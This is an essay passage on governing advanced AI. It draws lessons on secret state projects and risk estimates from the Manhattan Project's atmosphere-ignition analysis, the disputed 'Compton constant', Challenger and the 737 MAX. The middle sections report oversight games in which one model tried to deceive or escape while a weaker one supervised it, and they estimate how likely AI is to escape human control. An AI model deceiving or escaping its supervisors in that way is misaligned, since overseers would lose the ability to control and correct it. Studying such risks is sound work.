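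The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The Forethought researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who put the chance at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it. The researchers also suggest a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share slightly less advanced models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. However, the researchers have not seen a convincing way to stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits.

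R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution has produced calls for political control or public ownership. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not settle the question for AI, since few people would want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

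The Manhattan Project gives some idea of how a secret state programme handles a possible catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world.

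Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, recalled what happened next in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller then had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study it in more detail. Bethe said that by the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, he was completely certain ignition would not happen.

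James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was less calm. The flash lasted longer than he expected, and he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller analysis, LA-602, in August 1946. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses were always greater, the reaction would die out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate they thought was far too high.

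Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at extreme temperatures, where losses were less than three times the gains. But a bomb would have to consume about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material to heat enough air to such temperatures, and the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Other effects would cool the air further. The paper still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

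LA-602 came more than a year after Trinity, so we can't tell from it exactly what the scientists knew beforehand. In October 1945, trying to reassure his colleague Enrico Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, Teller told him that the risk had been greater at the first test because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. He may have exaggerated the earlier uncertainty to reassure Fermi.

Later work supported the conclusion. In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley publicly revived the fear, and the Livermore weapons laboratory ran new calculations in response. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reports that the laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air and assumed that nitrogen would react far more easily than measurements suggested. The reactions still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. Batzel called a self-sustaining reaction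 in the air or the sea "completely impossible".

The episode is mixed evidence on secret projects. The scientists took a strange idea seriously, and several people checked it, including some who doubted it. But the public had no say. Bethe explained the physics in print in March 1946, eight months after the test, and LA-602 stayed secret until 1973. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had raised the danger with civilian leaders, so they acted as the risk acceptance authority for everyone on Earth.

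### Compton's limit and the Compton constant

Many writers on AI cite the limit that Compton supposedly set for this risk. The story comes from a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, and the number varies with the teller:

| Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Horgan | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | The odds that Compton calculated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 3 in a million | The highest risk that Compton would accept |
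| Engels and colleagues | Less than 3 in 100,000 | The odds that Compton and others estimated |

The largest figure is 90 times the smallest. Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and there had been no chance of igniting the atmosphere. He also thought Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the matter. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) itself calls the story apocryphal.

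The number is also a strange result for this calculation, because LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost, which shows whether a reaction would spread but does not give a probability. Most of the risk would have come from a possible mistake by the physicists. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance that the air would burn if they had made one, the risk would be one in a million. If the chance of a serious error was instead 1 in 100, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times a limit of three in a million.

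Bomb designers made serious errors. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Whatever Compton calculated, Buck's account suggests he was unusually willing to lose to a rival. He told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and his co-authors contrast his limit on risk with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and want decision-makers on AI to keep their risk tolerance close to his.

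Engels, the physicist Max Tegmark and their co-authors proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. They hope to estimate it by studying how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In their tests, models played games in which one tried to deceive or escape and another tried to stop it. They estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system was good enough to beat its supervisor about 91% of the time in an ordinary contest. Their estimates ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company to 51.7% in a debate.

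These figures are not estimates of the Compton constant. The games were simple, the researchers told the models to misbehave, and an AI that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. Engels and his co-authors present the games as a first step towards more realistic tests.

They also point out that a small risk adds up if developers take it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brings a probability p of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control after n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a new generation every six months and a 1% risk each time, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after about 34 years. With a 10% risk, it falls to one half after a little over three years.

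Tegmark wants companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control of advanced AI, and he has put it at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that an agreed method used by several companies will create political pressure for safety rules. But Engels and his co-authors cite expert estimates ranging from negligible to high enough to make loss of control the most likely outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the probability as indeterminate, and loss of control as only weakly plausible on current evidence but still worth sustained study.

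The physicists understood how hot air loses energy, so they could make pessimistic assumptions about everything else and still show that the fire would go out. Nobody has found a comparable law that limits what a superintelligent AI could do. Without one, if a company or government reported a Compton constant of three in a million, the figure would mostly reflect its confidence in its own assumptions.

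### The rest of the Manhattan Project's record

The bomb project also shows that a state project can fail to keep its secrets. It had military security, isolated sites and no need to advertise, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

The Manhattan Project had no investors to satisfy, but it still did not wait. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted a result before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. The Trinity test took place the day before that conference opened, two months after Germany had surrendered. Partly to keep the test secret, the army did not warn or evacuate people living nearby, and fallout drifted over their homes. Congress did not extend its compensation scheme for nuclear testing to them until 2025.

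Some of the Manhattan Project's most useful caution came from a private company, DuPont. It built the first large plutonium reactor with 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists' design called for 1,500. When the reactor unexpectedly shut down in 1944, the extra channels let its operators add enough fuel to restart it. DuPont worked for a fee of one dollar, so it had no profit at stake. Its engineers had learned from chemical plants to leave a margin for unexpected problems.

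### Challenger and the 737 MAX

More ordinary technologies have longer records. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, on the programme's 25th mission, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight as high as 1 in 100, while managers had put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

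The chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, so even the engineers' figure was slightly optimistic.

Neither public nor private ownership protected the crew of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised Congress cheap and frequent flights and was trying to reach 24 a year. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers, who wanted to please an important customer, overruled their own engineers.

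Boeing, a private company, designed the 737 MAX under commercial pressure to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Software that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

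The government shared responsibility. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after that analysis.

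### Separating ownership from everything else

The Challenger disaster shows that public ownership does not guarantee caution, and the 737 MAX crashes show that fear for its reputation does not always restrain a company. Neither case can show that a different owner would have done better. Comparing the two accident rates would not help, because spaceflight is much more dangerous than airline travel, whoever runs it. NASA and Boeing also shared some problems, including ambitious schedules and managers who did not act on what engineers knew.

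Both disasters happened in public, which made thorough inquiries hard to avoid. The investigators questioned engineers, published internal documents and forced changes. A secret AI project might have a serious accident that few people heard about, so its managers could repeat the mistake.

Comparing public and private organisations that do the same job is a fairer test of the effect of ownership. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared American power plants and water suppliers subject to the same environmental laws. The publicly owned ones broke the laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them.

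One explanation is that a public body can appeal to politicians instead of complying, and that taxpayers or local customers pay its fines. Most of those violations were far from catastrophic, and a town's waterworks has little in common with a superintelligence project. But a state-run AI project would probably be harder to regulate, because the regulator would have to stop work that the head of government considered essential to national survival.
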